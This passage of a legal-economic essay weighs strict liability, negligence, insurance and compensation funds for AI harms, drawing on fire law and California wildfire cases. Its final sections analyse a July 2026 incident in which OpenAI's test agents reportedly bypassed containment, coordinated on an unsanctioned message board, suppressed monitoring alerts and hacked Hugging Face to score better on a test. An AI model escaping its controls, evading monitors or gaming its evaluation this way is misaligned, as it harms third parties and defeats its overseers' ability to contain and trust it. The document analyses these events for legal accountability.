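Bargaining can correct some of these results. A developer that bears all the liability for one customer expects to pay $420,000 if it runs the test. If it could persuade the company to limit the agent instead, it could skip the test and expect to pay $240,000 in damages. The developer would pay up to $180,000 for the limits, perhaps as a discount, and the company would accept anything above $50,000. Once the developer has run the test, the limits are worth only $60,000 to it. That leaves $10,000 for the two firms to share, and drafting the agreement might cost more than that.

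The developer also has to know who the customer is and what the agent controls, and be able to check that the limits stay in place. This is feasible when the model runs on the developer's own computers. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot offer discounts to users it doesn't know about.

Negligence does so well in the table because the table assumes the court knows everything. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also know what each precaution costs and how much risk it removes, and British judges heard decades of expert evidence on spark arrestors without settling either point. How courts judge care matters too. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* (Korsten, Franchini and Van Coile, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what owners spend on protecting buildings from fire. In the model, strict liability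 was the most effective rule for making owners take account of the full cost of a fire. Negligence also led to the best designs if courts required professional diligence, but not if they asked only whether the building met a detailed code, since a fixed code requires too much of some buildings and too little of others.

The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported resembles the code-based version, because it would protect a developer that published a safety plan and followed it before release. It is weaker in that the developer would write its own plan, whereas officials write building codes.

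A negligence rule may also make more information public. A claimant who has to prove carelessness must uncover a company's internal decisions, and some scholars think that damage to its reputation deters a company more than paying damages does. Ramakrishnan takes the argument seriously but doubts that disclosure requires a heavy burden of proof. The families suing OpenAI already allege that it rushed its safety tests, and they have good reason to, since evidence of bad conduct raises the damages. Claimants would have the same incentive under strict liability wherever courts award punitive damages.

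Lawsuits are expensive under any rule. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, so moving a $12 million loss from the 40 firms to someone else could cost another $12 million. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each claim costs more to fight under negligence. Shavell does not think theory can show which rule is more expensive overall.

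### Firms that cannot pay

This analysis assumes that the firm can pay the damages a court would award. A firm that cannot is called *judgment-proof*. If its assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, and so takes too little care.

Suppose the logistics company has only $2 million and is strictly liable. Without limits on the agent, it has a 4% chance of losing $2 million, which is an expected loss of $80,000. With limits, it spends $50,000 and still has an expected loss of $40,000, for a total of $90,000, so not setting them is cheaper. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it sets the limits, so it compares $50,000 with $80,000 and sets them. The limits become worthwhile for the company at $1.25 million of assets under negligence, but only at $2.5 million under strict liability. Below $1.25 million, neither rule gives it a financial reason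 to set them.

Ramakrishnan's argument about developers and bankruptcy rests on the same reasoning, and it applies most clearly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer however it released its model. Strict liability gives such a developer no reason to prefer a release that might do $1 trillion of harm to a more profitable one that might do $5 trillion. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell its managers that the safer release may save the business.

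Negligence has this advantage only if jurors would still excuse a careful developer after a trillion-dollar loss. If they would blame the developer whatever it had done, negligence gives it the same incentives as strict liability. The advantage is more plausible for the small logistics company, because its jury would be hearing a case about spoiled food.

Some owners make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Korsten and colleagues describe "phoenixing", in which the directors of a building firm liquidate it to escape its debts, then start again with the same assets under a new name. Software firms have few physical assets to leave behind, so they could probably do the same more easily. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) concludes from the judgment-proof problem that governments need to set safety rules in advance, because tort law may neither deter harm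 nor compensate victims when an AI system develops in ways its designers did not intend.

### Evidence from prescribed burning

Economists can calculate what firms ought to do under each liability rule, but it is harder to find out what people actually do. American law on *prescribed fire* offers some evidence. Landowners deliberately burn grass or undergrowth to improve grazing and wildlife habitat and to remove fuel that would feed a wildfire. Removing fuel also benefits their neighbours, who suffer if the fire escapes. Most states require ordinary negligence before the burner must pay for damage. A few apply strict liability, and others protect burners who follow certain rules unless they commit *gross negligence*, meaning a reckless disregard for other people's safety.

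*Liability, regulation, and endogenous risk* (Yoder, 2008) reported that fires escaped less often from private land, and did less damage, in states with stricter liability and regulation. According to Yoder's 2005 working paper, the study used federal records of about 380,000 fires between 1970 and 2002, leaving out ten years with poor data, and adjusted for differences such as population, land values and the number of other wildfires. States with strict liability had 12% fewer escapes than states with negligence rules, and the total cost of damage and firefighting was more than 90% lower.

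Yoder also looked at fires that federal employees lit on federal land, where state liability law does not directly apply. If strict-liability states just had safer weather or vegetation, fewer of these fires should have escaped in those states too. He found no such pattern, which makes it more likely that the law caused the difference on private land.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Only four states had strict liability, and the records left out one of them, Connecticut. Yoder estimated the saving at about $33,000 a year using average values but only $93 using median ones, so the larger figure depends heavily on a few big fires. Because the records also omit how many fires people lit, it is impossible to tell whether landowners in strict-liability states were more careful or burned less. Yoder warned that his results did not show that stricter laws are better, because less burning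 could lead to more wildfires.

*Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) compared burning in neighbouring counties on either side of state borders in the south-eastern United States, where the land and weather are similar. Florida and Georgia required gross negligence for liability, while Alabama, North Carolina and South Carolina required only ordinary negligence. Between 2008 and 2013, landowners obtained permits to burn an average of 7.6% of private forest, pasture and range each year in the gross-negligence counties, compared with 4.1% in the ordinary-negligence counties. The gap narrowed in the later years, probably because of drought.

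Wonkka and colleagues' finding on burning fits Shavell's prediction that lighter liability increases activity. Rules about written plans and trained managers made no detectable difference to the area burned, so requiring these precautions apparently did not discourage burning. However, the study counted permits rather than fires, and it did not measure harm. Wonkka and colleagues note Yoder's finding that more fires escaped in gross-negligence states but the costs were no higher. That could mean the extra escapes were small or the burners were better trained.

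Florida's law is the closest of these to the proposed shields for AI developers. It protects landowners who have a certified manager on site, a written plan, and enough people and firebreaks. The evidence suggests that a similar shield would increase the use of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the extra use would be worth its risks. Burning reduces the danger of wildfire for the same neighbours who bear the risk of escape, and about 99% of prescribed fires do not escape. Outsiders harmed by AI, however, often get no benefit from the system that harms them. The studies also do not show how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer, because burning involves one landowner and a visible fire.

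A single accident can change the liability standard that legislators accept. In 2012 Tennessee's House of Representatives passed, with one vote against, a bill to make people who conduct prescribed burns liable only for gross negligence. Days before the Senate hearing, a prescribed burn in Colorado escaped and killed three people. The bill's supporters then settled for an ordinary negligence standard.

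### California's utilities

California shows what happens when a company is strictly liable for losses it cannot pay. The state's constitution requires compensation for private property taken or damaged for public use, and an owner can sue for it through a claim called *inverse condemnation*. In *Barham v. Southern California Edison* (1999), a California appeal court applied this rule to an investor-owned electric utility because it supplies a public service much as a government would. A utility whose equipment causes a wildfire therefore has to pay for the burned property even if it was careful. Claims for deaths and injuries still fall under ordinary tort law.

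California's courts hold utilities liable for damage from their power lines, reasoning that everyone who benefits from the lines should share the cost. But the utilities have no certain way to spread that cost, because they can raise prices only if the state's regulators agree. In 2017 the regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because they thought it had managed its lines imprudently. When Missouri made its railways strictly liable for fires, it also made sure that they could insure their neighbours' property.

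In November 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims that it estimated at more than $30 billion. It later settled with the victims for $13.5 billion and paid about half of that in its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on its share price.

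The legislature responded in 2019 by creating a wildfire fund to keep utilities out of bankruptcy if their equipment started destructive fires. Shareholders and customers each provide about half of the money, and the fund holds about $21 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Eaton fire could bankrupt California's $21 billion wildfire fund*. A utility covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims itself, usually through insurance, and can then draw on the fund. If regulators later decide that it did not act prudently, it has to repay the fund, up to a limit. Victims are paid sooner and more reliably, and the repayment rule is supposed to keep the utility careful.

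In January 2025, the Eaton fire began near equipment belonging to Southern California Edison. It killed 17 people and destroyed 9,400 buildings, according to E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs* (2025). Economists at the University of California, Los Angeles estimated the property and capital losses at $24 billion to $45 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tens of millions of Californians could pay more for electricity* (2025) reports. Even the lower estimate is more than the whole of California's wildfire fund. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) accepts that the claims could exhaust it if Edison is liable. Customers had also paid for the insurance that would cover the first $1 billion, so Edison's shareholders might lose very little unless regulators find that the company acted imprudently.

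In September 2025 the legislature created a separate account for fires that start after September 19, so that claims from the Eaton fire cannot use it up. The California Earthquake Authority, which runs the fund, has since calculated that a fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) notes that this is more than double what the state committed in 2025.

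Edison has meanwhile set up a voluntary scheme for people who prefer not to sue. By July 2026 it had offered more than $750 million, according to Insurance Journal's *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). At the end of that month, Southern California Edison (2026) reported that it had received more than 4,000 claims and paid more than 2,400 claimants. The sums are small compared with the estimated losses. In February the fund's managers still did not know when Edison would ask them for money or how much, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council's *Approved CCRC Minutes of February 5 2026* (2026).

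A similar fund for AI catastrophes would be harder to set up. Utilities have captive customers, and regulators set their prices, so the state can add a charge to every electricity bill. AI developers compete with one another and with foreign firms that might not contribute. California underestimated what it would need even though it has long records of fires and can inspect power lines, and nobody has comparable records for AI.

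### Whether outsiders can insure themselves

If a company may be unable to pay, the neighbour could buy insurance instead. Hunt made this argument in *Ryan* in 1866, and Lord Hoffmann revived it in *Transco*. He suggested that a court deciding whether a use of land is "non-natural" should ask whether the owner of the damaged property could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage. He wrote that "Property insurance is relatively cheap and accessible" and thought people should insure their property instead of going to court. He offered *Transco* as a warning, since the parties had litigated all the way to the House of Lords over about £100,000.

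Steele and Merkin apply the point to fire. In 1886 the jurist Frederick Pollock described *Rylands v Fletcher* as a "duty of insuring safety", meaning that whoever created an unusual risk acted as his neighbours' insurer. Liability insurance barely existed then outside shipping and employment, but people had been insuring their own buildings since the late seventeenth century. Steele and Merkin argue that people would need this insurance under any liability rule, because a fire may start with nobody to sue. If the law also makes a landowner liable for fire that spreads to his neighbour's building, both have to insure against the same fire.

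Robert Gore was reportedly uninsured when Mark Stannard's tyres burned, so he bore a loss that a policy would have covered. Stannard's liability insurers had apparently been running the case, and Stannard did not know that the appeal was taking place. He told a local newspaper that he hoped everyone affected was all right, "because they are all friends at the end of the day".

Shavell's analysis partly supports Hoffmann. If both sides can buy insurance at a fair price, the need to protect people from large losses no longer favours either rule, and a legislature can choose between them for other reasons, such as their effect on care. Having the firms insure their own stock does nothing to encourage care. If the law required the 40 firms to do so and made nobody else liable, they would pay $480,000 a year in premiums, before the insurers' costs, and neither the developer nor the logistics company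 would have any reason to lower the risk. Property insurance works well alongside a liability rule, because an insurer that has paid the owner can sue whoever is liable, but it is a poor replacement for one.

Early fire insurers paid claims, but they also ran their own fire brigades and pressed for safer buildings. By contrast, a company insuring food in a cold store can't inspect or correct the AI model that controls the temperature.

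Outsiders may also be unable to buy the cover. The 40 firms probably could, because spoilage is a familiar risk. But many commercial property policies exclude losses caused by errors in computer systems, and a wrong setting from an agent might count as one. Some of the other victims would find it harder. Few people hold insurance against an agent that publishes an attack on their character or a thief who empties their cryptocurrency wallet, and the family of someone killed by a chatbot's user has lost far more than a life policy replaces. Hoffmann was writing about damaged property, and his argument is much weaker for other kinds of harm.

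### Insurance for the firms in the chain

Liability insurance for developers and deployers also helps outsiders, because it gives them somebody to collect from. Until recently, the general policies that most businesses buy did not mention AI, which often meant that they covered it. In 2025 the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

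Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay legal claims when a customer's AI system makes mistakes or performs worse than expected. A deployer may therefore be able to replace cover that its general policy has dropped, provided it knows about the change.

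This matters most when the deployer is small. If the logistics company has $2 million and its general policy excludes AI, the 40 firms can recover at most $2 million of their $12 million in losses from it. Under strict liability, the exclusion would also remove the company's reason to limit the agent, because the company would be judgment-proof.

Compulsory insurance could restore the company's reason to limit the agent. Suppose the law required the company to carry $12 million of cover. An insurer charging a fair price would ask $480,000 a year without limits on the agent and $240,000 with them, so the company would spend $50,000 on the limits. But if the insurer could not check whether the limits were in place, it would charge the same either way, and the company would not spend the $50,000. Insurers can inspect an agent's permissions fairly easily, while judging whether a developer has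 tested a frontier model properly is much harder. Weil's proposal to make developers carry more insurance for more dangerous models would therefore depend on insurers acquiring skills that few people have.

Requiring insurance that insurers will not provide can also stop an activity altogether. Texas passed a law to certify managers of prescribed burns, but by 2002 nobody had obtained a certificate, which Yoder attributes to the insurance the state required. Some people would welcome the same result for the most dangerous AI models, but it would seriously harm a small firm that uses an agent to run a warehouse.

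Insurers also depend on accidents happening independently. A house fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Bristol more likely, so premiums from many owners can pay for a few losses. If ten logistics companies run the same flawed model, they could all spoil their stock on the same night and claim a combined $120 million. An insurer can limit this risk by covering fewer customers of any one developer, but then each policy costs more to administer, and customers of the most popular models may find it hardest to get cover.

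An industry fund could compensate some victims whom insurance never would. The victim of a criminal who used an unidentified model has nobody to sue, and so no insurer to collect from, but a fund financed by every frontier developer could pay him. To keep developers careful, the fund would have to charge riskier ones more or recover money from careless ones, as California's fund is meant to do. The Price-Anderson scheme that Henson wants to copy shares the cost of a nuclear accident among the operators of a few dozen power stations, and federal inspectors visit every station. An AI fund would need similar inspections before it could set sensible charges.

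## The doctrines applied to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself. No customer had adapted them, and no criminal had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI is the only firm in the chain, so the case is simpler than the cold stores or the lawsuits over ChatGPT. The remaining question is whether any rule would make OpenAI pay.

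### Two and a half days in July

Hugging Face published the first account of the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It later reported that the agents had also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

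OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms released technical reports on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models being tested on their hacking ability had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

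Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to the test, while METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score it. On either account, the agents broke in to do better at a task OpenAI had set them.

### Lawsuits that do not ask for damages

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to keep all its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

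The day before, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. LASST says it has standing to sue because the hack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

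California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The second is that its testing is a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

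California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from those practices, return any money or property it obtained improperly, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted each Californian misled by a false promise about safety, the penalties could be enormous. The court orders probably matter more, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

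OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that Bonta was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

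Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face for its losses from the attack, and the company is not a party to LASST's suit. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full record of what the agents had done. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations". Asked about legal action, he said "We don't want to" and explained that a firm of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026).

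A private agreement may suit Hugging Face better than years in court, but it would leave out the owners of the five datasets unless the two companies chose to include them.

### Whether the agents' acts count as OpenAI's

Under California's AB 316, OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents. LASST relies on this rule, and Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as a distraction from OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI also could not point to a later person's choice, an argument it makes in the case about the shooting at Florida State University.

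If a court treated the agents as employees, OpenAI would have trouble showing that they were pursuing their own purposes. The agents behaved like an employee who cheats to meet a sales target, and employers are often liable for that. Yao's questions give a less clear answer, because OpenAI had set the goal and the attack served it, but the attack went beyond what the agents were allowed to do. That ambiguity would matter a great deal in most cases, where the answer helps to divide the blame between developer and user, but it matters less here because OpenAI was both.

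Attribution is harder if the claim requires knowledge. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The Act lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder, and the damages can include the cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything. This would help Hugging Face, because negligence law tends to ignore such losses. But the intruder must have acted knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. LASST answers that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A court could accept that and still doubt that software can know something on a company's behalf. AB 316 removes a defence but does not help a claimant prove knowledge.

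### Rylands and the missing escape

People described the agents as having "escaped", the word used in *Rylands v Fletcher*, and an English claimant could make a reasonable initial case under that rule. Running hundreds of agents with strong hacking abilities is an extraordinary use of a building, and anyone would recognise the danger if they got out. Lord Bingham's requirements in *Transco* would therefore be easier to meet here than they were for the water pipe in that case.

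The claim would probably fail on the escape requirement, as Gore's did. Stannard's tyres stayed on his land, and OpenAI's models may never have left its computers, even though their commands reached Hugging Face over the internet. A claimant could argue that an agent is nothing more than its actions and so goes wherever it acts. That is a reasonable way to talk about software, but it would stretch a rule that the House of Lords confined over decades to neighbouring land.

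The type of damage is a further obstacle to a claim under *Rylands*, which protects interests in land. The agents read private data and took credentials, and Hugging Face spent money investigating, but there was no physical damage such as fire or flooding.

The older custom of *ignis suus* made a householder liable for fires his servants caused, so it would have fitted the facts better if it had ever applied to anything except fire. The type of damage would still have been a problem, because the custom developed around burned houses and goods.

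### Which activity is abnormally dangerous

An American claimant would not need an escape, but would have to say which activity was abnormally dangerous.

The claim is weak if the activity is defined as developing AI in general, because most training and testing hurts nobody outside the company. A narrower activity, such as testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models without their usual safeguards, looks much more like blasting. Few companies do it, the public doesn't, and the danger comes from the ability being tested. The harm would also be the kind that makes the activity dangerous, unlike in the blasting case where frightened mother mink killed their kittens.

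Bonta's wording would not work for this purpose. He criticises OpenAI for testing dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". A court could reply, as the federal court in Virginia did about decaying petrol tanks, that this description makes carelessness part of the activity. The claimant would have to show that the testing remains dangerous even in a sound environment with proper oversight.

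The 80 losses of control are the closest parallel in this case to the fire chief's evidence in *Koos v. Roth* that about one field burn in eight escaped. They are less useful without the total number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would support strict liability, while eighty in ten million might not. A claimant would also have to separate tests that went wrong despite good precautions from those that went wrong because precautions were inadequate.

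Pusateri's reply to the lawsuit could hurt OpenAI on this point, because if every major laboratory has the same problem, perhaps reasonable care cannot prevent it. Delangue told CNN that OpenAI was not the only company responsible for recent attacks, and Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents the day before. OpenAI would do better to argue in court that the problem can be fixed, although that argument makes it easier to call the company negligent.

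Even if the activity were defined well, strict liability for dangerous activities would not bring Hugging Face much, because in American law it covers physical harm to people and property. It would matter more if agents from a similar test shut down a hospital's equipment. The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers internal development, but nothing in the accounts of this attack comes near its thresholds. The failed Rhode Island bill would have fitted better, since its test was whether the system's conduct would be wrongful or criminal if an adult human had done it. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy on liability for hacking would also fit better.

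### What OpenAI could have done

The evidence of carelessness is strong. OpenAI ran the hacking tests without its classifiers for high-risk cyber activity, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had therefore already paid to develop a precaution that would probably have raised the alarm.

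OpenAI can answer in part that a test of what a model can do is not much use if safeguards stop the model from doing it. But a company can turn off a guardrail's blocking and still let it alert staff. Under the Hand formula, the burden of those alerts would be small compared with the harm that hundreds of uncontrolled hacking agents could do, even if such an escape was unlikely.

The company now plans tighter network access, more confined environments, regular security testing and closer monitoring, including monitoring the reasoning that models write before they act. California courts generally do not let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so a jury might not hear about these changes. The existing guardrails are better evidence because OpenAI had them before the attack.

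Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Because this came to light only after July, it does not show that OpenAI knew its agents were getting out, but it may show that the company was not watching closely enough to find out, a different and perhaps worse kind of carelessness. Of the 80 losses of control, only those before the attack help to prove that OpenAI should have expected it.

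The duty of care is the weak point in a negligence claim by Hugging Face. The company's public services were not altered, and it mainly lost staff time, money and the secrecy of some data. A court might treat the intrusion as damage to property, but it might equally classify the harm as pure economic loss and dismiss the claim, however careless OpenAI had been. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would cover the break-in, because breaking into another company's computers would be a crime if a person did it. His malfunction inference would also apply easily, since OpenAI had built its test environment to prevent this behaviour.

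If Hugging Face won and proved recklessness, it could ask for punitive damages. The incident is close to the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, and the tests were expected to cause $50 million of payable claims and had a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The uninsurable risk would be $100 million. Because Hugging Face's loss is a tenth of the expected claims, it would receive a tenth of that amount, $10 million, on top of its $5 million. The chance of catastrophe would have to be 0.1% for it to receive the $100 million that Delangue asked for. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those two probabilities.

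Bonta's suit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about reasons not to investigate. Boone reports that the complaint relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and on its later research into how hard capable models are to supervise. A company that disclosed less would have given him less to quote. He tries to counter this incentive by making the gap between 27 disclosed incidents and 80 admitted ones part of his case.

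### Nothing for a product claim to attach to

An American product claim would fail because OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed these models. The fifteen states accuse the company of having "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but the attack came from an internal test, and failing to contain a model does not put it on the market. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida pleaded strict liability as well as negligence over ChatGPT, which it could do because the public uses ChatGPT.

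The new European directive would probably not help either. Testing an unfinished model may not count as commercial use, and Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. Kim van Sparrentak's proposal to extend liability to testing would address the first problem.

### Each doctrine against the three routes

In the break-in, a system acted outside the environment where its developer was running it. The answers under these doctrines change when a user uses a system to cause harm or when another firm builds on the model. Claims in the table are against the developer unless the row names the deployer.

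| Doctrine | The system acts beyond its operator's premises | A user turns it to harm | Another firm builds on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | Probably fails: commands leave the land, but the model may not | Fails: the developer supplied the model on purpose, so nothing escaped | Fails: the model left by agreement |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Possible for risky tests that cause physical harm; AI development in general is too broad | Unlikely: courts rarely apply it to suppliers of dangerous things | Unlikely: most such products, like a diagnostic tool, are not exceptionally dangerous |
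| Negligence | Strong if containment was careless and the harm is physical; doubtful for lost money | Possible if the developer skipped a precaution against that kind of misuse | Possible if the developer failed to test or warn; weaker if the other firm knew of the fault |
| Product liability | Fails for internal tests, because nobody supplied a product; possible for a defective agent on the market | Possible if the safeguards were defective; a good tutor with a bad pupil is not | Possible if the original model was a defective component |
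| Vicarious liability of the deployer | Possible if courts treat the agent as an employee; can cover purely financial loss | Little help: the user is the wrongdoer and may have no money | Possible: the firm that put the model to work answers for it |
| Non-delegable duty of the deployer | Adds nothing when the deployer is also the developer | Little help: the duty covers the deployer's contractors, and a criminal is not one | Useful if the developer was careless and cannot pay, but only where the activity is dangerous |
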